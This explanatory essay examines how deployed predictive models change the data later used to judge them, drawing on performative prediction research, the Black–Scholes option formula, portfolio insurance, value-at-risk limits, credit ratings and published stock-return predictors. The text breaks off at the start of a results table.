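# How widely deployed AI models reshape the data later used to judge them

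## What does it mean for a model to change the data it is judged on?

People usually judge a predictive model by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards. This comparison is harder to interpret when people act on the predictions, because their actions can change what happens. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought this problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, which opens with the example of a bank. The bank's model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The researchers call a prediction performative when its use changes the data it is meant to predict.

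Suppose 12 in 100 applicants in some group would default at the ordinary interest rate. The model puts their risk at 20%, so the bank charges them more, and at that higher rate 20 in 100 default. Anyone checking the model against the bank's records would think its forecast was excellent. A rival model that put the risk at 12% would look worse on the same records, even though it was right about how these applicants would have done at the ordinary rate.

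### The held-out test and the induced distribution

The standard way to check a machine learning model is to collect past cases, each with features (such as an applicant's income and payment history) and an outcome (repaid or not), and split them in two. Developers fit the model to one part, the training data, and test it on the other, the held-out data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope that the test cases will act as a fresh sample, so that the model's score on them shows how well it will do on new cases.

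That hope requires two kinds of independence. The model must not depend on the test cases, which is why developers keep them out of training. The test cases must also not depend on the model, but this requirement usually goes unstated. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) states it, noting that the prevailing methods assume features and outcomes come from one fixed distribution that does not change when someone tries to predict the outcomes. This assumption is harmless for photographs of dogs, but it can fail for loans as soon as the bank starts using the model.

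Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with one that depends on the model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The induced distribution, D(θ), is the distribution of data that arises once the model with parameters θ is in use, so each candidate model has its own. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data from D, then the bank's average error once it uses the model is Risk(θ, D(θ)), the "performative risk".

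A tester seldom has data from D(θ) for a model that is not yet running. The available records come from D(φ), where φ is whatever model was in use while they piled up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, split the error accordingly:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A held-out test on current records estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), the new model's error on data collected under the current model. In general, those records contain no information about how the error will change when people react to the new model.

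The change in the data can affect a model's score more than the difference between the models does. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. On the invented bank's existing records, the 20% model scores 0.1600 and the 12% rival scores 0.1664. If the bank used the rival instead, it would charge the ordinary rate, 12 in 100 borrowers would default, and the rival would score 0.1056. Some of that improvement is because outcomes are easier to predict when defaults are rarer. Still, the term in brackets is −0.0608, more than nine times the margin by which the rival lost on the existing records.

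D(θ) is a simplification. It assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever was deployed before it, which is unrealistic for a neighbourhood that has gone without credit for ten years. It also leaves out every cause of change except the model. The bank does not normally know which distribution each model would produce, so it can only deploy one, look at the new records and retrain. Repeating this may lead to a stable model, one that best fits the data its own use produces, but that model may not have the lowest error in use.

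### Four routes into the test data

The definition doesn't specify how the data change. A deployed model can change outcomes, which cases people observe, the labels or reference answers, or the inputs. The loan with the raised interest rate is an example of a changed outcome.

The bank also decides whose outcomes it sees, because it never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. A later test therefore scores the model only on approved applicants, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that such scores misrepresent accuracy for the full pool. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how bad this can get with a simple example, which can be read as a loan book in which everybody would repay. One applicant in ten has the feature x = 1 and the others have x = −1. The model's score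 is θx, where θ can lie anywhere from 0 to a ceiling B, and applicants who score zero or more get the loan. If the bank had everyone's repayment records, the best fit would be θ = 0, which gives both groups the same score. But any model with θ above 0 refuses everyone with x = −1. The records then hold only people with x = 1, all of whom repaid, and the best fit to those records is θ = B, which gives the other nine-tenths of applicants the lowest possible score.

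When B is 5, that model's average penalty (cross-entropy, which grows as a model assigns less probability to what happened) is 0.007 on the visible records and about 4.5 on the whole population. A model that treats everyone alike scores 0.69. No applicant in the example changed their behaviour.

Labels change when the person who writes the reference answer has already seen the model's answer. For example, if an annotator deciding whether a comment is abusive copies the model's suggestion, the reference answer will agree with the model whether or not the model is right. The feedback can be even more direct in training. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes language-model systems in which the current model guides the generation and selection of data for the next round of learning.

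A model can change the inputs it is tested on. People who have used a chatbot for a year may write differently, so a test that draws on their recent essays would contain different prose from the test it replaces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives a banking example in which customers react to the model by changing their payment patterns, and the correlations in the old records stop holding.

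The right fix depends on how the model changes the data. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank might address the interest-rate effect by predicting default at a given rate. That would not address customers rearranging their finances, which the researchers consider the harder problem, or recover the missing outcomes of people the bank turned away.

### Leakage, overfitting, outside drift and gaming

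Held-out scores can also be wrong for more familiar reasons, such as test answers leaking into training data. Language models train on huge crawls of the web, and evaluators often do not know what a model has already seen, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) measures the effect of such leaks by building a new set of questions to match a public one. If statistical tests show that both sets could have come from the same source, and a model still does clearly better on the public set, the paper attributes the difference to the model's exposure to that set.

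Even without a leak, developers who test many versions of a model on the same cases and keep the best one will overfit to the test and end up with an inflated score. Hardt's (2015) post *The reusable holdout* uses a cartoon to show that if you test enough colours of jelly bean for a link to acne, one will appear "significant". A version of the post on Google's blog Policy by the Numbers uses the example of a prediction contest, where a team that adjusts its model after seeing a held-out score makes the model depend on the held-out data.

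With leakage and overfitting, the model depends on the test cases when it shouldn't, and testing it on new cases from the same source fixes the problem. New cases don't fix performativity, because they also come from D(θ). A score on them correctly measures how accurate the 20% model is at a bank that uses it, but doesn't show what the applicants were like before the bank set the rate, or how a different model would have done.

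Data can also drift for reasons unrelated to the model. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital runs a model, with a triage model that alters when patients arrive. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) bring out a practical difference in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*. In ordinary distribution shift, the new distribution is the same whichever model the developer picks, so the developer may be able to gather some data from it beforehand. Under performativity, the new distribution does not exist until someone has chosen a model. The two can look identical in the records. For example, if a recession starts in the month a bank launches its model, defaults rise whether or not the model contributes to them.

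Deliberate gaming is the hardest of these to separate from performativity. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kehrenberg and colleagues reply that performativity doesn't require anyone to manipulate the system. They give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it stops being the fastest. But the two overlap when applicants make their finances look better to get a better score, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. Tuning a model to climb a leaderboard is different, because it changes the model but not the test questions.

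### Self-confirming and self-defeating predictions

The idea is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. The word "performative" comes from Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), which used it for utterances that carry out an act instead of reporting one, such as naming a ship or making a bet. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a solvent bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. Whoever spread the rumour can then point to the failure as proof.

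A self-confirming prediction is one whose use moves outcomes towards the prediction. The use of a self-defeating prediction moves them away. Kirev and colleagues fit both into one formula. Let p be the probability of an event when no model is in use. Once the model has predicted the event, the probability becomes

a₁p + a₂

where the two constants set the strength and direction of the effect. For a gloomy prognosis that worsens the patient's course through stress, they set a₁ = 1 − a and a₂ = a. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.25, the chance that the disease progresses rises to 0.70. For a warning of heavy traffic that sends drivers elsewhere, a₂ is 0 and a₁ is below 1. If a₁ is 0.5, the chance of a jam drops from 0.6 to 0.3, and a warning that would have been right more often than not is now usually wrong.

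Sometimes a model is used in order to change the outcomes it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can spend money on helping them. The better the help works, the less accurate the predictions look, because more of the pupils flagged as unlikely to graduate do graduate.

When a prediction is a probability, it can be hard to say whether the outcome has moved toward it or away from it. Suppose the bank's model correctly puts a group's default risk at 12%, the bank finds that alarming and raises the group's interest rate, and 16% default. The outcome has moved away from the 12% prediction, but a loan officer who remembers only that these customers were "risky" will see the extra defaults as confirmation.

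### MacKenzie's four categories

MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a study of how financial theory altered financial markets, offers the classification that much later work uses. His subject is economics, but the categories carry over to the bank:

- Generic performativity means that people use the model at all: loan officers open it with each application.
- Effective performativity means that the use makes a difference. Perhaps decisions take a day where they took a week.
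- In Barnesian performativity, which MacKenzie names after the sociologist Barry Barnes, the difference makes the world more like the model. This is the self-confirming case.
- In counterperformativity the difference makes the world less like the model, as with a self-defeating prediction.

The last two are special cases of effective performativity, which is a special case of generic performativity. A quicker decision is an effect, but it does not necessarily change how accurate the default forecasts are.

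Merton's phrase was already available, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several other names for the same idea, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect". MacKenzie added another because "prophecy" suggests something that works through belief, whereas a model built into software and routine procedures can have effects even if its users doubt it or have never heard of it. A clerk can quote the interest rate on the screen without knowing that a risk model produced it. Merton's phrase also implies that the original belief was wrong or arbitrary, but a sensible model can change its own data too.

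MacKenzie's most insistent point is that a theory can be used without having an effect. He cites Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah on the American auctions of radio spectrum, a celebrated use of game theory. He reads them as suggesting, in effect, that the auctions would have turned out much the same without the theory. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) claims that deployed machine-learning systems reach at least the effective level. By MacKenzie's standard, deployment isn't enough to support that claim. Loan officers may open a risk score and then ignore it, so the effect has to be shown case by case.

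Showing that a model changed the data requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model, and other causes are seldom easy to rule out. MacKenzie accepts this even for his best-known case, the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. If prices move closer to the formula after traders adopt it, their use of it may have caused the change, but so may something else that changed in the same years.

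## Did the Black–Scholes formula make itself true?

The best-known candidate for a model that changed its own test data is the stock option pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Robert C. Merton reached the same result by another route. The world's first modern options exchange opened in Chicago that year. Prices there fitted the formula badly at first, then very well for about a decade. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) argue that the market changed until the formula fitted, partly because traders were using it, and that the formula hadn't simply discovered a pattern already in the prices.

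### What the formula computes

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price (the strike price) on or before a set date. A put gives the right to sell. *Commodity Option Pricing Efficiency Before Black Scholes Merton* (Chambers and Saleuddin, 2019) gives an example from the papers of the economist John Maynard Keynes. In February 1922 Keynes paid £1.375 a ton for the right to buy 50 tons of copper at £58.50 a ton three months later. By then copper sold for £62.125 a ton, so he exercised the option, sold the metal and made £2.25 a ton before commissions. If copper had dropped to £50, he could have let the option lapse and lost only the £1.375 a ton he paid for it.

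Black, Scholes and Merton made it standard to price such a right by working out what it would cost to build something else that pays exactly the same.

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $110 or $90 at the end of the month, and that borrowing is free. A call with a strike price of $100 will pay either $10 or nothing. You could buy half a share for $50, using $45 of borrowed money and $5 of your own. If the share rises, your half is worth $55, and you have $10 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, your half is worth $45, just enough to repay the loan. This "replicating portfolio" pays what the call pays in both cases and costs $5, so the call should cost $5. If the call traded at $7, you could sell it, build the portfolio for $5 and keep $2 whatever happened. Traders call riskless or nearly riskless profit from a price discrepancy "arbitrage". You don't need to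 know the probability that the share will rise to calculate the call's price.

Real share prices move all the time, so the holder of a replicating portfolio has to keep adjusting it. To work out the cost, the three economists assumed that people can trade at the market price without moving it, pay no commissions, borrow and lend at the same riskless rate, and freely sell shares they have borrowed ("short selling"). They also assumed that share prices move without jumps and that returns follow a bell curve of constant width. For a call that its holder can exercise only on the final day, on a share that pays no dividends, the price is

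C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, r the riskless interest rate, and σ the volatility, which is the standard deviation of the share's returns over a year. N(d) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below d. The first term is the value of the shares in the replicating portfolio, and the second is the loan.

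A trader can look up or closely estimate every input except the volatility, which depends on how the share price moves between now and the final day. But the trader can run the formula backwards to find the implied volatility, which is the value of σ at which the formula returns the price people are actually paying. For Keynes's copper option, it was about 12%.

This allows two tests of the formula. One compares the implied volatility with the share's later volatility, to see whether options are overpriced or underpriced overall. The other compares options on the same share that expire on the same day but have different strike prices. These should all have the same implied volatility, because it is meant to describe the share, which is the same for all of them. Prices can pass either test while failing the other.

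### Chicago after 1973

Many people saw options as gambling for most of their history. Illinois outlawed them in 1874, and the United States came close to banning them after the crash of 1929. A small market run by brokers in New York survived. MacKenzie and Millo argue that economics helped to make the trade respectable again, and was therefore crucial to the creation of exchanges like the Chicago Board Options Exchange. That is a large effect on whether the market existed, but it doesn't show that prices moved towards any particular formula.

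Option prices didn't fit the formula at first. To one early user of the model, calls on the new exchange looked 30–40% overpriced, roughly as if the $5 call in the example above were trading at $7. A trader who trusts the formula sells the call and buys some shares as protection. If enough traders do the same, their selling pushes the call's price down towards $5. They don't need to be able to derive the formula. From 1975 Black sold sheets of computed option prices, which traders could compare with the prices offered on the floor. Texas Instruments advertised a calculator for Black–Scholes prices in the *Wall Street Journal*.

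Market conditions were also getting closer to the formula's assumptions, as trading costs fell and borrowing became easier. *Option markets and implied volatility* (Mixon, 2009) mentions, for example, a cut from 50% to 25% in the margin for options market makers, which is the share of a position that these professional dealers had to fund themselves.

MacKenzie and Millo attribute the formula's success to both cheaper trading and traders' use of computed prices, but these are different kinds of cause. Cheaper trading would have made the formula more accurate even if no trader had heard of it, because the cost of a real replicating portfolio would then be closer to what the formula assumes. That improvement counts as an effect of the formula only if the formula, or the economics around it, helped make trading cheaper. When traders buy and sell based on computed prices, the formula directly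 affects the market prices that people later use to test it. In practice, each development would have strengthened the other. For example, traders who pay less to hedge can profit from smaller discrepancies, and their trades will therefore push market prices closer to the formula's.

MacKenzie and Millo also think the performativity of economics has limits. A new exchange benefits traders who did nothing to set it up, so people who cared only about their own profit would have left the work to others. They argue that exchanges can overcome this problem because an exchange is also a community with moral expectations of its members. The market that came to fit the theory thus depended partly on behaviour the theory leaves out.

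### The good years and the crash

The formula's fit to market option prices was poor until about 1976, excellent from then until the summer of 1987, and poor again afterwards. MacKenzie counts the middle period as Barnesian, or self-confirming, performativity.

The formula's "excellent" fit was to a cleaned-up version of the market's prices. The most thorough early tests were by Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had also been an options trader. He used the exchange's own records to study the 30 most active classes of option between August 1976 and August 1978. At one point Polaroid's shares stayed at $37.50 while the same call on them traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. The highest price was almost 8% above the lowest, and no formula could match all three, so Rubinstein used weighted averages. He also dropped records from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when he considered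 the pricing artificial. MacKenzie thinks this was sensible, but points out that it often removed the most frantic trading.

Options on whole share indexes began trading in 1983, and for four years their prices nearly passed the second test, which compares options with different strike prices. The exchange's history, Cboe's *Dawn of a New Era Brings on the Existence of Skew*, describes puts with a strike 5% below the index and calls with a strike 5% above it trading at nearly identical implied volatilities.

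On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 20%. The S&P 500 future, a contract that is supposed to move in step with the index, fell by 29%. (Some investors were using portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy built on the same theory, which may have made the fall worse.)

Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated how unlikely the 29% fall in the futures price was on the formula's assumptions. If volatility is 20% a year and there are 252 trading days, the standard deviation of a single day's return is 20% divided by the square root of 252, or about 1.26%. The formula uses logarithmic returns, so a 29% fall is a return of log(0.71), or about −34%, which is 27 standard deviations below zero. Under the bell curve, the chance of a fall at least that large on a given day is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰, and the universe is only about 5 × 10¹² days old. Even if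 volatility were 60% a year, the fall would be about nine standard deviations.

The crash also made the replicating-portfolio argument fail in practice. The argument depends on someone being able to keep adjusting the portfolio, but on the Tuesday after the crash, as MacKenzie recounts, dealers could not start or continue trading even in some of the biggest companies. Arbitrage should have closed the gap between the index and its future, but for a while the gap remained.

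Index options have had a "volatility skew" ever since. Those that pay out after a large fall have higher implied volatilities than other options on the same index with the same expiry date, so insurance against a crash costs more than the original formula implies. In 2006, MacKenzie thought it would be unusual to find anyone still trading directly on that formula. Traders had adapted the model in many ways, though the replicating-portfolio method was still fundamental.

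An economist testing the formula in 1985 would have compared it with prices set partly by people reading them off sheets computed with the same formula. In the terms used for the bank's risk model, these data came from D(θ). The good result could be an accurate measure of how well the formula described option prices on an exchange full of its users. But it was no evidence that the formula was right about crashes, because the people setting those prices weren't charging extra for the risk of one.

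### Did the formula ever come true?

Brisset (2017) argues in *On Performativity* that the Black–Scholes formula never made itself true, even in the years when it worked best. He takes the crash as empirical proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the formula.

Brisset is right about share prices, because the formula assumes they don't jump and they did. Its users could pull option prices towards the formula's values because they traded options, but they had no comparable way of making share prices move smoothly. Option prices could still match the formula while its assumptions about shares were false, and judging by the record, that seems to be roughly what happened between 1976 and 1987. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, had already called the formula's performativity "incomplete and historically specific", which is compatible with most of what Brisset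 says. The two disagree mainly about how much has to come true before a model counts as self-fulfilling.

A harder objection is that option prices might have moved towards the formula anyway, simply because it was a good formula.

MacKenzie doesn't believe that traders can make every formula come true. He asks the reader to imagine that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake, that their published formula gave half or double the correct price, and that nobody noticed. With the doubled version, the call in the earlier example would trade at $10. Anybody could sell it for $10, build the replicating portfolio for $5 and keep the difference, while anyone who kept buying calls at that price would systematically lose money. MacKenzie concludes that the mistaken formula could not have lasted.

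This is convincing if somebody can take the other side of the trade cheaply. It is less convincing for the American market of the 1870s, which Mixon reconstructed from prices that brokers published in a financial weekly between January 1873 and June 1875. He estimates that for a share with a volatility of 30%, a one-month option with a strike at the current price had an implied volatility of 54%. On a $100 share, ignoring interest, the formula would price that call at $3.45, but it cost about $6.21, or 80% more. A more cautious version of his estimate is about 50% more. The higher estimate is not far from MacKenzie's factor of two, and these prices seem to have persisted for more than two years. A few wealthy men such as the financier Russell Sage sold the options, and small speculators could only buy, so there was hardly anyone to undercut the sellers.

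The factor-of-two argument also limits how far the formula's users in Chicago could have moved prices. If building the replicating portfolio for a $5 call costs 50 cents in commissions, the call can trade anywhere between $4.50 and $5.50 without offering anyone a riskless profit. Within that range, traders who all carry the same price sheet could well determine the price. Outside it, arbitrage should pull the price back, whether traders learned the replicating portfolio from Black and Scholes or found it by trial and error. As trading costs fall, the range narrows, and a roughly correct formula will look more accurate even if nobody uses it.

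### Option markets without the formula

People traded options for centuries before the formula was published in 1973. If they were already paying roughly the prices it gives, then its use explains less of its good fit to market prices in the late 1970s than MacKenzie and Millo suggest.

Some traders certainly knew the main idea. Mixon cites an American journalist who in 1846 described buying a call while selling half the corresponding shares. The buyer profits from a large move in either direction and is protected against small ones. This position is the reverse of the half-share portfolio in the example above. Sotiropoulos and Rutterford (2014), in *Performativity and Financial Markets*, find more evidence of such knowledge in London at the end of the nineteenth century. They rely on a pamphlet by a writer named Higgins, who explained how experienced brokers built portfolios with the same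 payoffs as an option and measured risk by something close to a share's average deviation. They don't reject performativity, but they object that MacKenzie ties it to a single academic model, when brokers' rules of thumb can shape a market too.

A mathematical theory existed by 1900, when Louis Bachelier, a student in Paris, wrote a thesis that treated bond prices as a random walk. He used this to work out strike prices and the chance that a buyer would exercise an option. His predictions fitted the observed values reasonably well, according to *An Equation and its Worlds*. Performativity probably doesn't explain the fit, because his examiners' generation took little interest in finance and there is no sign that Paris traders used his equations to price options.

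Traders in the older markets knew roughly how to price an option, but how close they came to the right price varied from market to market. Moore and Juh (2006), in *Derivative Pricing 60 Years before Black–Scholes*, compared the formula with prices from the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. They had daily data on warrants (long-lasting call options) from 1909 to 1922, and one broker's quotes for ordinary calls from 1908 to 1911. They conclude that investors had an intuitive grasp of pricing long before the formal theory.

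Mixon compared his data from the 1870s with American options from 2001 to 2004, looking for seven patterns known from modern markets. For example, shares whose prices move more have higher implied volatilities, and implied volatility rises when the share price falls. He found all seven in both periods, though some were stronger in the later one. Market-wide movements explained about 19% of the changes in a typical share's implied volatility in the 1870s and about 43% in the later period. Mixon's (2008) *The Crisis of 1873* adds that, before that year's crash, option prices reflected traders' growing concern about a large fall.

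The overall level of prices had changed much more. Options on the share with a volatility of 30% had an implied volatility of 54% in the 1870s, but would have had an implied volatility of 36% in 2001–04. The $6.21 call would have cost $4.14, still 20% above the formula's price but much closer to it.

To find out when this happened, Mixon followed options on one company, McDonald's, from 1971 to 1990. Before the Chicago exchange opened, their implied volatility exceeded the share's recent volatility by 16.2% on average. Afterwards the average gap was 1.2%. He saw little evidence of a break at any other date. The gap shrank somewhat after the cut in market makers' margins, but a long fall in the share price ended at the same time, so he suspects the cut was not the cause. He concludes that the exchange caused most of the change, because it let many more people sell options, and that the formula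 played "a key supporting role".

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The McDonald's series is good evidence that something important happened in 1973, but weaker evidence of what it was. The formula was published the same year the exchange opened, so any change that year could be due to either or both. The source of the prices also changed then. Mixon's figures for the earlier years come from options that dealers advertised in newspapers, and his later ones from prices on the exchange. Advertised prices may include a large mark-up for small customers, so some of the apparent fall in option prices could be the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

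If calls really were 30–40% overpriced when the exchange opened, and traders with price sheets took two or three years to correct this, an average over 17 years would hardly show it. The speed of the correction matters because a quick one would favour the exchange as the explanation, while a gradual one would make it more plausible that the formula contributed.

A market with modern trading conditions but no formula would help answer the question, and Chambers and Saleuddin come close to finding one in Keynes's metal trades. Copper and tin futures already traded on a central exchange in the 1920s, and they were easy to sell short, unlike shares in Johannesburg. The researchers compared the prices of 135 options that Keynes traded between 1921 and 1931 with the formula's prices, calculated using the volatility each metal went on to have, and found an average error of 15%. They estimated that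 the error was between 32% and 50% for Mixon's figures from the 1870s and the Johannesburg data, and about 12% for modern markets.

Metal dealers who had never seen the formula therefore set prices almost as close to it as traders who had used it throughout their careers. This comparison calls for caution because the trades come from one investor in two metals, some of the individual errors were large, and the modern figure is for shares. But these are actual trades, while the older share data are only quotations. Chambers and Saleuddin point out that there is no evidence anyone dealt at the prices advertised in the 1870s, so the old market may have been less overpriced than it looks. Either way, their result suggests that easy trading can bring the general level of option prices close to the formula even when traders don't use it.

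The best evidence for MacKenzie and Millo's thesis may come from the years when the formula was wrong and prices matched it anyway. When a formula is right, competition between traders can explain why prices approach it. Competition is a poorer explanation for index options between 1983 and 1987, when insurance against a crash cost no more than the formula's price and, judging by what happened next, was too cheap. But a trader who picks one volatility for an index and computes every price from it automatically produces equal implied volatilities, so the equal volatilities in the data look like an effect of using the formula.

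It could also reflect a quiet period. Traders who had never seen the market fall 20% in a day might have sold crash insurance too cheaply even without a formula. In Mixon's data on share options from the 1870s, the skew moved from negative to positive and back, and Rubinstein found that it also changed sign in the 1970s, so options hadn't always traded at equal implied volatilities. Index options have no earlier record to check, because they began trading ten years after the formula was published.

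## Which other financial models changed their markets, and in which direction?

The theory behind the Black–Scholes formula also gave investors a way to protect themselves against falling share prices. So many of them used it that it may have worsened the 1987 crash, which the formula had made look impossible. If so, use of the theory moved option prices closer to its predictions but share prices further from them. Use of other financial models has also moved markets towards or away from the models' predictions, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

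### Portfolio insurance

A pension fund can limit its losses on shares by buying put options, but this is expensive. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland realised that a fund could instead copy a put by trading the replicating portfolio (MacKenzie and Bamford, 2018, *Counterperformativity*). Leland set up a firm to sell this "portfolio insurance" with two partners, including Mark Rubinstein, who had run the early tests of the formula. More and more institutional investors bought the insurance as share prices boomed in the 1980s.

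Copying a put means selling shares as their price falls. Suppose a fund wants its shares to be worth at least 95% of today's price in six months, their volatility is 20%, and interest is zero. Under the formula, the fund should hold about 67 shares today for every 100 it insures. If the price dropped 10% tomorrow, it should hold only 38, and if the price dropped 20%, only 13.

The formula assumes that trades don't move the price. This is reasonable when one fund sells 29 shares in every 100, but less so when many funds follow the same rule. Insurers mostly sold S&P 500 futures, which are quicker to sell than hundreds of different shares. Their selling pushed the futures price below the index, so arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the shares. Share prices then fell too, and insurers following the formula had to sell more.

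Investors were protecting $60–90 billion of shares in this way, a former staff member of the presidential task force on the crash writes in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*. If they had all followed the rule in the example, a 10% fall would have required them to sell roughly $16–23 billion of shares. On the day of the crash, Leland's firm didn't try to make all the sales its method required. According to Leland's account, reported by MacKenzie and Bamford, the firm's futures trader warned that doing so would make prices "go to zero".

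People still dispute how much these sales contributed to the crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, concluded that portfolio insurance had made the crash worse both directly and indirectly, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (1988), which regulates American futures markets, disagreed. It found in its final report that the theory of a downward spiral relied on assumptions that might not match how people really traded. It also argued that such a spiral could explain at most a brief realignment between futures and share prices, which was a result of the wider fall and not its cause.

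Some investors would have sold even without the formula, because selling in a falling market is not a new idea. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, treats portfolio insurance as one of several fashions that contributed to the crash. In *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000), a Derivatives Strategy round table held 13 years after the crash, the moderator still called dynamic hedging one of the most controversial topics in finance.

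The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. If the insurers' sales contributed at all, they made large falls more likely. The formula's assumptions rule out such falls, so the effect was self-defeating. Its size also depended on how the market worked, and the same sales might do less damage under different trading rules. MacKenzie (2004), in *The Big Bad Wolf and the Rational Market*, describes later attempts to redesign the market to prevent another crash, and stresses that people design modern financial markets.

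### Value-at-risk limits

Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a bank's one-day 99% value-at-risk is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks use these estimates to limit how much their traders can hold.

Suppose a bank limits its 99% value-at-risk to $10 million and assumes that returns follow a bell curve. Its value-at-risk is then about 2.33 times the daily volatility times the size of its position. When volatility is 1% a day, the bank can hold about $430 million of shares. If its estimate of volatility doubles to 2%, it can hold only $215 million, so it has to sell half its shares. If 20 banks use the same model and the same limit, they have to sell $4.3 billion of shares at once. If their selling raises measured volatility to 2.5%, each bank has to sell another $43 million.

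In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) use the term for risk from shocks that the financial system generates and amplifies. They compare it to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. Thousands of strangers would almost never fall into step by chance. But once a gust of wind starts the bridge swaying, everyone on it adjusts to the same movement, so they are almost certain to end up walking in step, which makes the bridge sway more.

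A value-at-risk estimate can be self-confirming or self-defeating, depending on when the bank makes it. In a turbulent market, a high estimate makes banks sell, which makes prices more turbulent and confirms the estimate. In a calm market, a low estimate lets every bank build up a large position. When something goes wrong, they all have more to sell, and losses can be much larger than estimated.

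The evidence that value-at-risk limits worsen crises is mostly a convincing mechanism and a few episodes. Danielsson and Shin discuss the 1987 crash, the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and the dollar's collapse against the yen that October. Banks adopted value-at-risk widely only in the 1990s, so the 1987 crash can support the general idea of endogenous risk but not the claim about these limits. In a later survey, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand attribute a large part of the volatility in crises to feedback within the financial system. It is hard to tell how much of that volatility comes from the limits, because frightened traders also sell without them.

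### Credit ratings

Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The grades affect how easily companies can borrow, partly because many large investors must hold only, or mainly, well-rated debt. A downgrade can therefore raise a company's borrowing costs and make default more likely, as the higher interest rate did at the invented bank.

Manso (2013), in *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, models a company whose interest rate depends on its credit rating. The company's owners decide when to default on its debt, and a higher interest rate makes them default sooner. The rating agency wants its rating to be accurate, but which rating is accurate depends on the interest rate that the rating produces.

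Two different ratings of the same company can both be accurate if the rating affects the interest rate the company pays. Suppose an agency gives grade A to companies with a default risk below 5%, B to those between 5% and 10%, and C to those above 10%. One company's risk would be 4.8% at the interest rate for grade A, 11% at the rate for B, and 15% at the rate for C. Grades A and C would both be accurate, but B would not, because it would lead to a risk that belongs in C. Economists call A and C "multiple equilibria" because checking either grade against the company's later record would give no reason to change it.

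Now suppose the company's business worsens slightly, adding 0.3 percentage points to its default risk at every interest rate. Grade A would lead to a risk of 5.1%, so it is no longer accurate. Grade B is still inaccurate, which leaves only C. An agency that cares about accuracy has to downgrade the company by two grades, and its default risk rises from 4.8% to 15.3%. Manso shows that even accurate agencies can cause abrupt downgrades or immediate default after small shocks, and concludes that agencies should also consider how their ratings affect the borrower's chances of survival.

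This effect is self-confirming, but Manso's result is theoretical. Real default records are hard to interpret because agencies tend to downgrade companies that are already in trouble. *Credit ratings and investments*, by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, avoids this problem by running the same laboratory market with and without an agency. Ratings strongly affected where participants invested, mainly by changing what they believed other investors would do. Inflated ratings tended to improve results by encouraging people to invest together. The experiment is good evidence that ratings can coordinate investors, but it doesn't measure how many real companies have defaulted because of a downgrade.

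### Published predictors of stock returns

Papers in leading finance journals between 1973 and 2016 reported more than 200 characteristics that seemed to predict which shares would do better than others. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have done well recently to keep doing well. To test such a predictor, researchers typically sort shares by the characteristic, buy the fifth predicted to do best and sell short the fifth predicted to do worst. The predictor's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

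These returns often shrink after the original study. The researchers may have overfitted by trying many characteristics and publishing the ones that happened to work. Or the pattern may have been real until investors read about it and bought the underpriced shares, which raised their price and lowered their later returns. Comparing returns before and after publication can't distinguish between these explanations.

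*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) separates the effect of overfitting from the effect of investors learning about a study by looking at returns between the end of the study's data and its publication, a gap that averaged 56 months. The study didn't use returns from those months, so they should already show the full effect of overfitting, but most investors haven't yet seen the study.

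They followed 97 predictors from 80 studies, with data up to 2013. Their main regression, which compares each predictor with its own earlier returns, implies these averages:

| Period | Return per month | Decline from original sample |
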